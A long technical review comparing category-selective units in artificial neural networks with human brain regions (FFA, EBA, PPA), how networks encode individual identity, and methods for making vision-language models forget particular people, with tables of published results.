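Whether a correlation is high depends on what a perfect model could achieve. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should resemble a person's brain as closely as another person's brain does. The noise ceiling, by contrast, measures how consistent one person's responses are across repeats of the same images. If people's brains differ, a model can fall short of the noise ceiling and still match a person's brain as well as any other person's does.

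Applying this standard requires a correction for noise. If r₁₂ is the correlation between two systems, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are their reliabilities, the corrected correlation is

r = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

Reliability is the correlation a system's responses would have with a second, equally good measurement of the same responses. Each person in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw each of the 515 photographs three times, so Dipani and Ratan Murty could estimate the reliability of the brain responses by comparing those from one viewing with the average of those from the other two. A network has no noise, so its reliability is 1.

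They compared each person with the other seven and took the median as that person's human-to-human ceiling. They then ran the direct comparison on 35 trained networks of many designs, using the layer that best matched each region, and every network fell short of the ceiling. The table gives the results for the network that matched the brain best overall, a vision transformer trained on pictures with accompanying text.

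| Region | Agreement between people, average response | Best network's shortfall | Agreement between people, RDM | Best network's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| EBA | 0.99 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| PPA | 1.01 | 0.31 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

For average responses, these shortfalls imply correlations of roughly 0.66 with the FFA and 0.74 with the EBA. That is a substantial resemblance, but people's regions agree almost perfectly. In many of the networks, the face-selective units matched the FFA less well than the EBA did, although the EBA is elsewhere in the brain and prefers a different category. (The EBA has an advantage here, since most photographs that show a face also show a body.)

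Correcting for noise changes these figures considerably. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.71 between people and 0.56 between networks and people across nine regions, presumably without the correction. If the reliability were 0.72, the correction would raise 0.71 to 0.99 but 0.56 only to 0.66, and the gap would grow from 0.15 to 0.33. The larger gap is fairer because a comparison of two people contains noise on both sides, while a comparison with a network contains it on only one. But it depends on the estimate of reliability, and the values above 1 in the table show that such estimates are inexact.

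The shortfalls are larger for RDMs, probably in part because the distance formula counts every unit equally. If a network has a hundred nearly identical units for one feature and a single unit for another, the first feature will dominate the distances, whatever its importance in the brain.

Dipani and Ratan Murty checked whether they had picked the wrong units. Making the selection stricter or more lenient did not close the gap, and neither did a second localizer made from frames of colour videos. They also tried replacing the localizer by picking, for each voxel, the unit whose responses to a separate set of 485 photographs correlated best with the voxel's, and then averaging the chosen units. The typical network still fell short by 0.22 for the FFA and 0.26 for the EBA. This check is the most convincing because it chose units specifically for how well they matched the region's voxels.

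### Where the units and the regions disagree

A correlation doesn't identify which photographs cause the mismatch, so Dipani and Ratan Murty looked for photographs to which one network and one person's brain responded very differently, and guessed what those photographs had in common. Guesses made this way will always fit the data that suggested them, so the researchers tested each one on new photographs, the seven other people and the ten networks that matched the brain best, and three differences held up.

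The face-selective units responded much more strongly to human faces than to animal faces, while the FFA responded about equally to both. Prince and colleagues found that removing face-selective units harmed the recognition of dog breeds more than almost anything else. This is compatible with the units' preference for human faces, because a unit can respond far more to a human face than to a dog's face and still respond more to a dog's face than to a chair.

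Body-selective units responded much more to bare arms and legs than to covered ones, whereas clothing made little difference to the EBA's response. Dipani and Ratan Murty suspect that the units rely on surface cues such as exposed skin. They had also expected the units to exaggerate the difference between human and animal bodies, as units did for faces, but found little evidence of that.

The third difference was that the PPA responded much less to scenes with people in them than to scenes without, while the scene-selective units showed this effect only weakly.

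The pattern suggests that the units are more closely tied to the particular pictures in the localizer than the brain regions are. The selection procedure can't explain this difference by itself. The localizer's faces are all human, for example, so the procedure doesn't favour units that also respond to animals, but researchers locate the FFA with the same pictures. The brain must therefore have learned, or started with, a broader category of faces than these networks have.

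### Predicting the brain without the selective units

Dipani and Ratan Murty also built encoding models to test whether predicting a region well depends on the units that share its preference. They built the models from three sets of units in the same layer: all units, all except the selective ones, and only the selective ones. They fitted the weights on 485 photographs and tested the predictions on the 515.

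Leaving out the selective units barely affected the predictions, and using them alone made the predictions substantially worse. An earlier version, presented in the Vision Sciences Society's *Face and Body Perception* (2025), found no significant effect of leaving them out across 13 networks. The same conclusion held in the main study with sparse, non-negative weights, so negative weights on units with the opposite preference can't fully explain it.

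Dipani and Ratan Murty call this a lesion, but they fitted new weights after the removal, so other units that carried the same information could replace the removed units. In that respect, the procedure is closer to Miao and Dobs's retraining experiments than to Prince and colleagues' lesions.

Khosla and Wehbe's experiments suggest why units that aren't face-selective can predict the FFA's responses. They trained some of their networks without any photographs of a region's preferred category, and the resulting models of the region mostly still preferred that category. If the FFA responds to visual patterns that are common in faces but also occur elsewhere, units that detect those patterns could predict its responses.

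The drop in accuracy with only the selective units is harder to interpret because they are a small minority of most layers, and a model with fewer units usually predicts less well. The comparison did not include random groups of the same size. If such groups had done even worse, the selective units would still be unusually informative, though not sufficient on their own.

### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

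Prince and colleagues tested whether some weighted combination of face-selective units follows the FFA's responses. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested whether the units as a group respond as the FFA does without any reweighting. A network that passes the first test can still fail the second.

Suppose a network has ten face-selective units. Nine output 4 for a human face and 1 for an animal face, and the tenth outputs 2 for a human face and 4 for an animal face. All ten output 0 for everything else. The tenth unit can pass a localizer even though it responds more strongly to animal faces, because the localizer contains no animal faces. A brain region responds equally to both kinds of face.

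| | Human face | Animal face |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten units | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 × one of the nine + 3 × the tenth | 14 | 14 |

The plain average exaggerates the difference between humans and animals, much as the real units do. An encoding model can correct this without negative weights by giving the unusual unit more weight. The network contains the information but distributes it among its units in different proportions from the brain.

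This also fits an estimate by Feather and colleagues that fitted models already reach about 90 per cent of the agreement between individual brains on some common benchmarks. Those models can use every unit in a layer, with whatever weights best match the brain. This is why they come close to the human standard when the selective units, taken as they are, do not.

The figures from the two main studies can't be compared directly either. Prince and colleagues' 0.58 is a raw correlation for one network after fitting, while Dipani and Ratan Murty's implied 0.66 is a noise-corrected correlation for a different network without fitting. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the units do better without an encoding model.

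Accurate predictions of a region's responses also do not show which units matter to the network. In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle fitted two encoding models to one person's FFA, both using the same layer of AlexNet. One had ordinary weights and the other had sparse, non-negative weights, but they predicted new responses about equally well. The researchers then silenced the 1 per cent of units with the largest weights in each model and measured the network's accuracy on every ImageNet category. The accuracy losses for the two sets of units had a correlation of only 0.149 across categories. Silencing the sparse model's units reduced accuracy on categories whose pictures often show faces, such as trombones and balance beams, whereas silencing the ordinary model's units reduced accuracy on container ships and poles.

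The constrained model is therefore the better choice for using the brain to decide which units to remove, at least on this evidence from one person and one layer. However, the units it identifies may not perform the same function as the FFA.

### What a match over broad categories leaves untested

Some reported matches rest on far fewer than 515 comparisons. The correlation of 0.88 between Topo-Omni's face cluster and the FFA, for instance, covers only ten conditions. With so few, one strong preference can produce a high correlation almost by itself. A hypothetical region might respond 3 to faces and between 0.8 and 1.2, in equal steps, to nine other categories. If a group of units had the same response to faces but the other nine responses in reverse order, the correlation between the two profiles would still be 0.92.

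Hundreds of photographs make the test much harder to pass this way, but a mixed set still contains many easy contrasts between pictures with and without people. Finer comparisons need more pictures from within one category. *Encoding models uncover fine-grained feature selectivity for bodies, hands and tools* describes such an experiment, in which three people each spent six sessions in the scanner. Their brain areas distinguished between bodies, hands and tools at the level of single images. A localizer that groups hands and torsos together as "bodies" would miss the distinction between hands and bodies.

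Comparisons with fMRI also leave out timing, because fMRI adds up activity over several seconds. According to The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), cells in the face regions of macaques respond at first to pictures of any object, then rapidly switch to responding only to faces. The switch probably coincides with a change from detecting a face to analysing what it looks like. A unit in an ordinary convolutional network gives one number per image, so its response cannot switch in this way. It could match the cell's summed response without reproducing either stage.

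For faces, the most important omission is identity. A network could perfectly predict how strongly the FFA responds to each of the 515 photographs and still fail to tell two sisters apart. Networks trained to identify people do not obviously fill this gap. *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks* (Jiahui et al., 2023) found that the last layers of such networks, which training had tuned to tell individuals apart, matched brain responses and people's similarity judgements much less well than somewhat earlier layers did. The earlier layers' match with people's judgements mainly reflected categorical attributes of faces, and the networks were less accurate models of how people tell individuals apart.

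## Where a network holds the identity of a particular person

A unit can respond to every face and to nothing else, yet carry no information about whose face it is. To help with identification, it has to respond differently to different people and similarly to different photographs of the same person. The invented responses below, to pictures of two sisters and a cup, show that preferring faces is separate from distinguishing between people.

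| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, first photograph | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Anna, second photograph | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Beth, first photograph | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Beth, second photograph | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cup | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Unit A detects faces perfectly but gives the same number for both sisters. Unit B also responds only to faces. Its output varies with the photograph, perhaps because of the lighting, but averages 5 for both sisters. Unit C tells the sisters apart every time, but a localizer would discard it because its average response to faces is no higher than its response to the cup.

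One measure of what a unit contributes to identification is the share of its variation across face photographs that comes from differences between people:

r² = Σ (m_p − m)² / Σ (x − m)²

Both sums run over all the photographs, where x is the response to a photograph, m_p is the average response to the person in it, and m is the average over everyone. The value is 0 for unit B, 1 for unit C, and undefined for unit A, whose response doesn't vary. The two kinds of preference overlap, since van Dyck and Dobs could identify people better from face-selective and mixed-selective units than from units with no preference. But a lesion aimed at face-selective units could miss some of the units that a network uses to tell people apart.

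*Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026) describes current image-and-text models as good at locating a person in a scene but weak at encoding who it is. Its system therefore uses an image-and-text model only to find the region of the picture that the user means. A separate identity encoder turns that region into a list of numbers, which serves as the key for looking the person up.

### One unit per person or a pattern across many

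A network could have a separate unit for each person it recognizes, or it could represent each person as a pattern of activity across many units that also respond to other people. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* explains the second scheme with units that each represent a typical face and respond according to how closely a new face resembles it.

A network can distinguish far more people by using patterns of activity across its units than by giving each person their own unit. Ten units that are either on or off can represent ten people with one unit each, but they have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns. The usable number is smaller, because photographs of one person produce slightly different patterns, which the network has to treat as the same person. Removing one unit would stop the network from recognising one person if each person has their own unit, but would make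 everyone slightly harder to recognise if the network uses patterns.

Researchers often describe the second scheme as a face space. Each unit is an axis, so a layer with 512 units gives every photograph a position in 512 dimensions. Photographs of the same person should lie close together, in a region that belongs to that person. Face-recognition systems call the list of numbers for a photograph its template, and usually compare two templates x and y by the angle between them:

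cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

The cosine is 1 for templates that point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 0 for templates at right angles. For templates of two units, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. A system accepts two photographs as the same person if the cosine of their templates exceeds a chosen threshold, so it in effect identifies a person by the direction of the template.

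### How little of a layer is enough

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, tested which scheme a face-recognition network uses. The network had 101 layers and was trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. They gave it about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people and recorded the outputs of the 512 units in the layer that produces the template. They then drew 50 random subsets of these units at each of several sizes and measured how well the outputs of each subset alone could be used to match photographs of the same person.

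They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the system scores two photographs of the same person as more alike than two photographs of different people. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was close to 1.0 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16 units, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two. It didn't matter much which units they kept.

At an AUC of 0.95, about 150 of 3,000 photographs of other people would, on average, look more like the target than a genuine photograph of the target does. So 16 units are enough for a fairly good judgement about one pair of photographs, but a search through thousands of people needs many more.

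The result rules out a layer in which each person depends on a unit of their own, because removing 97 per cent of the units would then have made nearly everyone unidentifiable. Duplicate units don't explain the result either, because 95 per cent of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in absolute value, so each unit seems to carry different information about identity.

Parde and colleagues also measured what the same units carry about gender and viewpoint (how far the head turns from the camera).

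| | Accuracy with all 512 units | Units with a significant effect | Average share of a unit's variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | AUC close to 1.0 | 100 per cent | 69.1 per cent |
| Gender | 91.1 per cent correct | 71.5 per cent | 0.45 per cent |
| Viewpoint | Error of 7.35 degrees | 54.7 per cent | 0.20 per cent |

The figure for identity is somewhat inflated because, with so many people and only about six photographs of each, even names assigned at random would explain about 16 per cent of the variation. The count of units with an effect of gender is probably too high as well, because the test treated several photographs of one person as independent. Neither problem is large enough to change the pattern. A single unit contains a good deal of information about identity and almost none about gender or viewpoint, but the whole layer contains information about all three. With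 32 units, predictions of viewpoint were at chance, while identification was nearly intact.

Each of the 512 units carried a mixture of identity, gender and viewpoint information, but the three separate much better along directions that combine many units. Parde and colleagues found these directions with principal component analysis, which gives first the direction along which the templates vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Identity lay mainly along the first 150 or so directions, gender along roughly the next 50, and viewpoint along those after about the 200th.

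The units needn't line up with anything meaningful, because rotating every template in face space by the same amount changes the output of every unit but leaves every cosine the same. Training a network to get the angles right therefore doesn't favor giving a particular person, or gender, its own axis. This argument is weaker for layers that replace negative totals with zero, because rotating their outputs would change what the network computes.

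Parde and colleagues also apply their findings to brain recordings. A unit's weak responses help to identify people as much as its strong ones do, but a researcher who recorded from one of these units might call it tuned to the people who evoke strong responses. The team proposes calling such units "identity-separator units" instead.

### Units that seem to prefer particular people

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, looked for tuning to particular people in a VGG-16 trained to recognise faces. They used ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. They counted a unit as identity-selective if its responses differed significantly between people (p < 0.01), and said that it encoded a particular person if its response to that person was also two standard deviations above its average for all 50. Some units encoded one celebrity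 and others encoded several. Units that encoded several were more common in later layers.

A unit can easily meet the second criterion by chance. Suppose a unit is not selective for any one person and its average responses to the 50 people follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is calculated across those averages, at least one of them will exceed the threshold about two times in three. Many "single-identity" units could therefore be the separators that Parde and colleagues describe, labelled with whichever person happened to produce the highest average response.

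The tests on new faces support this reading. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the outputs of the identity-selective units and found that they could distinguish 50 other celebrities who had not been used to select the units. The classifiers also worked on cartoons, caricatures and two-tone pictures, though less accurately, and on upside-down faces. Classifiers could barely sort objects using the same units, and they could not identify people at all using the units that had failed the first criterion, even when the two groups of units were the same size. A unit that responded to only one celebrity would not help distinguish 50 new people, so these units must respond to features that many people share to different degrees.

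Many of the units that encoded several people responded to people who looked alike. In the two layers where photographs of each person formed clear clusters, 24.9 and 36.5 per cent of these units encoded celebrities who were neighbours in face space. Each such unit's region covered about 5 or 6 per cent of a two-dimensional map of the space. This arrangement falls between the two schemes, since a person's identity depends on several overlapping regions that each contain several people.

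Wang and colleagues also removed units, either at random or by selectivity. They then trained a classifier on each layer's remaining outputs, rather than using the damaged network's own identifications, to measure how much information about identity had survived.

| Units removed from every convolutional layer | Effect on identification |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent, at random | Slight loss, mostly in later layers |
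| 30 to 50 per cent, at random | Marked loss in later layers |
| 70 to 90 per cent, at random | Identification fails |
| All that encode one person | About the same as removing 10 per cent at random |
| All that encode several people | Close to the intact network |
| Both of these groups | About the same as removing 30 per cent at random |

The network could therefore still identify people fairly well without the units that encode one celebrity. Wang and colleagues conclude that the identity-selective units are critical, but they did not match the random lesions to the selective ones in size, so the experiment can't establish that these units matter more than others. If the units that encode one person make up a tenth of the network, removing them did no more harm than removing any other tenth.

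Wang and colleagues' random lesions look far more damaging than those of Parde and colleagues, who removed 97 per cent of the units in the final template alone, with modest effects. Wang and colleagues removed units from all 13 convolutional layers, so the losses accumulated. Removing 10 per cent from each layer leaves about a quarter of the routes through those layers intact (0.9¹³ = 0.25), and removing 30 per cent leaves about 1 per cent. When they removed 30 per cent of the units from a single layer, later layers usually lost little.

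They also compared the network with real neurons by correlating the two sets of dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) for the same 50 celebrities. Middle and late layers matched 53 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of one monkey. The last layers matched 667 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of epilepsy patients, although the main comparison with people used only the ten celebrities those neurons encoded most often.

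### Units that respond to a face and a written name

The best evidence for units devoted to one person comes from models trained on images and text together. The search for them began with a 2005 study in which Quiroga and colleagues described a neuron in a patient's brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar behaviour in CLIP, where one filter in a late layer responded to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and the word "spider". By contrast, a face detector in an older network, trained only on images, responded to photographs of people's faces but not noticeably to drawings or text.

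Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a filter in every version of CLIP they examined. They collected about 650 images that activated the filter to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Over 90 per cent of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to Mike Pence, Steve Bannon and hats with Trump's campaign slogan. Goh and colleagues compare such a filter to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

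According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP has no dedicated filter for the vast majority of people it recognises and represents them with a combination of filters. The Trump filter, for instance, contributes to representing Pence. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* describes a similar case for San Francisco. CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from there, but the researchers found no filter for the city and suspected that a direction across many units held the information.

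A filter that responds to names and slogans also makes identification harder to test. A model might name a politician correctly because of a banner in the background. Text easily misled CLIP, which labelled a picture of a meerkat as an iPod when "iPod" was written across it. Testing whether such a model recognises the face therefore requires pictures without text or other giveaways. The filter's strong responses to Trump also don't show that CLIP would fail to recognise him without it.

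Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of dependence in text-only models in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for single units tied to 200 well-known people and places in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. When they multiplied the output of the unit for Barack Obama by −3, a score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump fell only to 0.996. Suppressing the matching unit had a selective effect for 131 of the 200. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the six other models tested. Reversing a unit's output also does more than remove it, which was also true of the suppression of Topo-Omni's face units. The result makes person-specific units more plausible in a model that learns from text, but it concerns facts attached to a name, not the recognition of a face.

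### Features from sparse autoencoders

If identity lies along directions that combine many units, researchers need a way to find those directions. The usual tool is now the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's output as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any one image. *Position* (2025) describes a common version. For an input x, the autoencoder computes feature values z₁ to z_M and rebuilds the input as

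x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

where c is a constant and each d is a direction in the original space. Training minimises

L = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + λ Σ |zₖ|

The first sum rewards an accurate copy, and the second discourages the use of many features at once.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to image encoders and to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. *SAVERA* (2026) cites an experiment by Pach and colleagues in which changing sparse autoencoder features in a vision encoder altered what an image-and-text model wrote. This work concerns visual concepts in general, and the more direct evidence about identity comes from face-recognition networks.

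In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) expanded the 512-number templates of two such networks into 65,536 features. Some features responded to photographs of only one person. The researchers were looking for features that apply to many people, so they set these aside as memorised training data and examined others that responded to infants, beards, glasses or baseball caps. When they edited the beards out of 16 photographs, the beard feature's average activation fell from 1.67 to zero. The templates of the original and edited photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.73, well above that network's threshold of 0.25, so the network would still have accepted them as the same man.

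The discarded features are the closest thing in this work to a separate place for one person, but they may reflect the autoencoder more than the network. An autoencoder with 65,536 features can devote one to somebody who appears in a great many of its training photographs, even if the network itself represents that person in the same distributed way as everybody else. It would be more informative to remove the feature and test whether the network became worse at matching that person's photographs but not other people's.

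Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, tested how much changing a single feature harms identification. They used four networks and a smaller autoencoder with 8,192 features, of which about 32 were active for each face. For every feature, they took one template from each pair of photographs, added the feature's direction at the same length as the template, and compared the result with the other, unaltered template. Before the change, the networks missed between 0.20 and 0.33 per cent of genuine matches, at a threshold that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of strangers. The most disruptive feature raised the rate of missed matches by no more than 0.50 percentage points.

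We would expect this if identity is spread over many features, but the geometry explains part of it. Adding a direction at right angles to a template turns the template by 45 degrees. If that direction is also at right angles to another photograph's template, the cosine between the two templates falls to about 0.71 times its original value. A pair that started at 0.6 would end at 0.42, still a match at a threshold of 0.25. Todorov and colleagues added features but did not remove them, so the test can't show whether anybody's identity depends on a feature that is already active. Their autoencoder's copies had average cosines of only 0.77 to 0.83 with the original templates, so the features may not contain all the information about identity.

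Features also change from one training run to the next. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows mathematically that this is likely with ordinary sparse autoencoders, and proposes changes that make the features more stable. A feature that responds to one person in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the network stores that person's identity in that direction. The evidence would be stronger if the same direction reappeared in other runs, especially with an autoencoder trained on photographs that did not include the person.

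## Changing or removing a model's recognition of people

European and Californian law lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, so someone may ask a company to remove its model's ability to recognize them. A developer may also want a model that describes the people in a photograph without naming them, or may need to correct a model that keeps mistaking one person for another. In each case the developer has to find something different inside the model, and the model should keep its other abilities.

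Making a model forget one person requires finding what distinguishes that person's face from others, or what links the face to a name and other facts. Stopping a model from naming anyone requires finding something that all those links depend on. Correcting a misidentification requires finding why one person's photographs produce a pattern that the network assigns to someone else. A localizer finds none of these directly, because it selects units that prefer faces in general. Nobody appears to have used a localizer to choose what to edit for these purposes, so the evidence on how useful face-selective units would be is indirect.

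### What counts as forgetting

A network that only compares faces has forgotten a person when it can no longer match their photographs. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) requires that a forgotten person's templates no longer distinguish them from other people, while everyone else remains as easy to find as before. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) contrasts forgetting a person with removing the influence of a single training picture, which could leave the network still able to recognise the person from other pictures.

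Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can store facts about a person as well as recognise their face. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a small projector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, define forgetting as losing the private facts that go with a face but not the ability to describe it. They reason that hiding someone's hair colour protects nobody, because the user has already seen the picture. A model could meet this definition and still recognise the face.

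The FIUBench benchmark has 400 computer-generated faces, each with an invented background, health record and criminal history, and 20 questions about each person. A model first learns all 400 people and then has to forget 5 per cent of them, or 20 people. Because the people are invented, the researchers could train a comparison model that had never encountered those 20 people, which shows what complete forgetting would look like. The disadvantage is that facts learned recently from a few tidy examples may be easier to remove than facts about a celebrity learned from thousands of web pages.

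### Pruning chosen units

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced a method called MANU. They ask the model about the people it should forget and the people it should keep, sometimes with a photograph and sometimes in text alone. For each unit, they calculate an importance I on both sets of questions and then a score

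S = I(forget) / I(keep)

They prune the units with the highest scores by setting their weights to zero, which is a permanent lesion.

The importance is the sum of four measures. One of them is

|A_photo − A_text| / (A_photo + A_text)

where A_photo and A_text are the unit's average output, ignoring its sign, for questions with and without a photograph. This measure and two of the others are zero for a unit that responds identically to both kinds of question. MANU could therefore overlook a unit that responded equally to a person's face and written name, which would be an obvious candidate for removal.

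Liu and colleagues tested MANU on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using invented people from another benchmark, MLLMU-Bench. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions when the model had to forget 10 per cent of these people.

| Units pruned | People to forget, per cent correct | People to keep, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 46.7 |
| 2 per cent | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| 5 per cent | 37.8 | 41.6 |
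| 10 per cent | 34.8 | 34.2 |

Pruning 2 per cent of the units was fairly selective. Increasing this to 10 per cent lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points for the people the model was meant to forget, but by 10.7 points for the people it was meant to keep recognising.

Later tests on other models had worse results. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, found that MANU cut correct answers about the people to be forgotten from 84 to 46 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but also cut those about the people to be retained from 83 to 46 per cent. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, taught three sizes of Qwen3-VL about 60 invented people, then tried to make them forget five. After pruning, each model still recalled 98.6 per cent of the details about those five, the same as before. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of a person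 is spread over many units. That fits what Parde and colleagues found in a face-recognition network, but pruning too few units or the wrong ones would give the same result.

Pruning face-selective units would be even less precise, because it would affect every face and, judging by Prince and colleagues' lesion experiments, the recognition of some other things. Even a developer who wants the model to name nobody would still want it to tell faces from other things. Suppressing such units nearly prevented this in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. A localizer could shorten the list of candidate units for a method like MANU, but it would miss units that tell people apart without preferring faces.

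### Removing a direction from the activity

If identity lies along directions that combine many units, a developer can leave the units in place and remove a direction from their combined output x:

x′ = x − (x · d) d

Here d is a direction of length 1, and x · d is how far the output extends along it.

Suppose two units respond (5, 2) to Anna, (5, −2) to her sister Beth and (0, 0) to a cup. The average face is (5, 0), so a localizer identifies the first unit's axis. Removing that direction leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the network can still tell the sisters apart, although faces stand out less from objects. To make the network forget Anna, a developer would instead remove the direction from the average face to Anna, which is the second axis. Both sisters then become (5, 0), and the network can't identify either of them. With hundreds of units, other people's differences from the average face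 rarely lie entirely along Anna's direction, so recognition of most people would suffer less than recognition of Beth does here. It would probably suffer most for people who resemble Anna.

*SAUCE* (2025) finds its directions with a sparse autoencoder trained on a late layer of the image encoder. While the model runs, it multiplies the features that respond to a concept by a negative number, which reverses them rather than only removing them. Training the autoencoder for LLaVA-1.5-7B took about 54 hours on one graphics processor. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) uses a similar method, with a single autoencoder for eight people, but applies it to how an image generator draws people rather than to recognition.

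Such methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can switch the edit off. They suit a company that runs the model on its own computers better than one that publishes the weights.

### Editing selected weights

Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, change the weights of only one layer. Their method, SLUG, starts from CLIP's tendency to give a person's photographs and name similar descriptions. It calculates a gradient, which lists how much a small change to each weight would alter that match. It calculates a second gradient for a general collection of pictures that the model should still handle well. Each layer then gets two scores:

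importance = |g_forget| / |θ|

alignment = cos(g_forget, g_keep)

where θ stands for the layer's weights, the g's are its gradients, and the bars mean length. A layer with high importance and low alignment can change the match a great deal while barely affecting other pictures. SLUG shifts that layer's weights along the forgetting gradient and searches for the step size that gives the best balance.

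Cai and colleagues applied SLUG to the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B to remove ten celebrities, one at a time. The model named them correctly in 99.5 per cent of photographs before the edits and in 2.8 per cent on average afterwards. Its score on a general test of questions about pictures fell from 61.3 to 60.2, but its score on a perception test fell by 12.5 per cent on average, and by 20 per cent after they removed Lady Gaga. The perception test includes questions about celebrities, so the edits may have damaged the model's recognition of other people.

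Correcting a wrong identification could work similarly, but the closest example uses medical images. For each image that a vision transformer gets wrong, *X-Edit* (2026) corrupts the input, restores the original activity one layer at a time, and finds the layers where this does most to recover the correct label. It then edits those layers in their "null space", looking for a weight change Δ that makes Δx zero for the inputs x that should be protected. For faces, the protected inputs would have to include people who look like the misidentified person. A face localizer could help choose which layers to consider, but not which weight change would separate two similar people.

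### Fine-tuning a model to forget

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. To make it forget, developers reverse the usual objective for some of the data. One version, gradient difference, minimises

L = −L_forget + L_keep

Each term on the right is the ordinary loss on one set of questions, so training makes correct answers less likely for the people the model should forget and more likely for everyone else. Gradient ascent uses only the first term. A third method replaces L_keep with a penalty for departing from the original model's answers about the people to keep. A fourth trains the model to give a reply such as "I cannot answer that."

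Ma and colleagues tried all four on LLaVA-Phi-mini-3B. "Keywords revealed" is the share of important words from the correct answers that the model still produced. "Trace of training" comes from a membership inference test, which takes the least likely words in an answer and checks whether the model gives them a higher probability than it would if it had never learned them.

| Model | Usefulness on everything else | Keywords revealed | Trace of training |
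|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the 20 people | 88.6 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Gradient difference | 61.6 | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Staying close to the original answers | 78.2 | 41.2 | 42.1 |
| Training to refuse | 64.5 | 6.9 | 64.2 |

Gradient ascent removed the facts almost completely but halved the model's usefulness. The method that preserved the most usefulness left much of the private information in place.

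A developer could restrict this kind of training to face-selective units to try to reduce damage elsewhere. Miao and Dobs's experiments suggest this approach has a limit, because after more training their network recovered its ability to identify people even with its face filters switched off.

### Declining to name someone and failing to recognise them

A model's refusal to answer questions about people is poor evidence that it has lost the information. The model that Ma and colleagues trained to refuse revealed fewer keywords than the model that had never learned the people, but its trace of training was about five times as strong. A model with no information about a person will still produce some correct answers by chance, so a lower score suggests that the refusing model has the information but doesn't output it.

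Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested naming and recognition separately in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Using photographs of ten real celebrities, they compared 13 methods of trying to make the model forget three of them. They asked the model to name the person in each picture and also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture showed a particular celebrity.

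| Method | Forgotten people named, per cent | Retained people named, per cent | Forgotten people confirmed, per cent | Retained people confirmed, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 81 | 98 | 99 |
| UNDIAL | 0.3 | 3 | 64 | 83 |
| RAZOR | 6 | 40 | 93 | 95 |
| SLUG | 4 | 21 | 89 | 95 |
| MMUnlearner | 0 | 87 | 41 | 99 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 99 | 4 | 99 |

After treatment with UNDIAL, the model named almost nobody, but when asked yes-or-no questions it still confirmed the identities of most of the people it was supposed to forget. This isn't enough to prevent identification, because a user could go through a list of names. *RAZOR* (2026) reports that its method cut the naming of four celebrities in another model from 97 per cent to 5 per cent or less, but the UNDIAL results suggest that a model can score this low on naming and still recognise many of the people.

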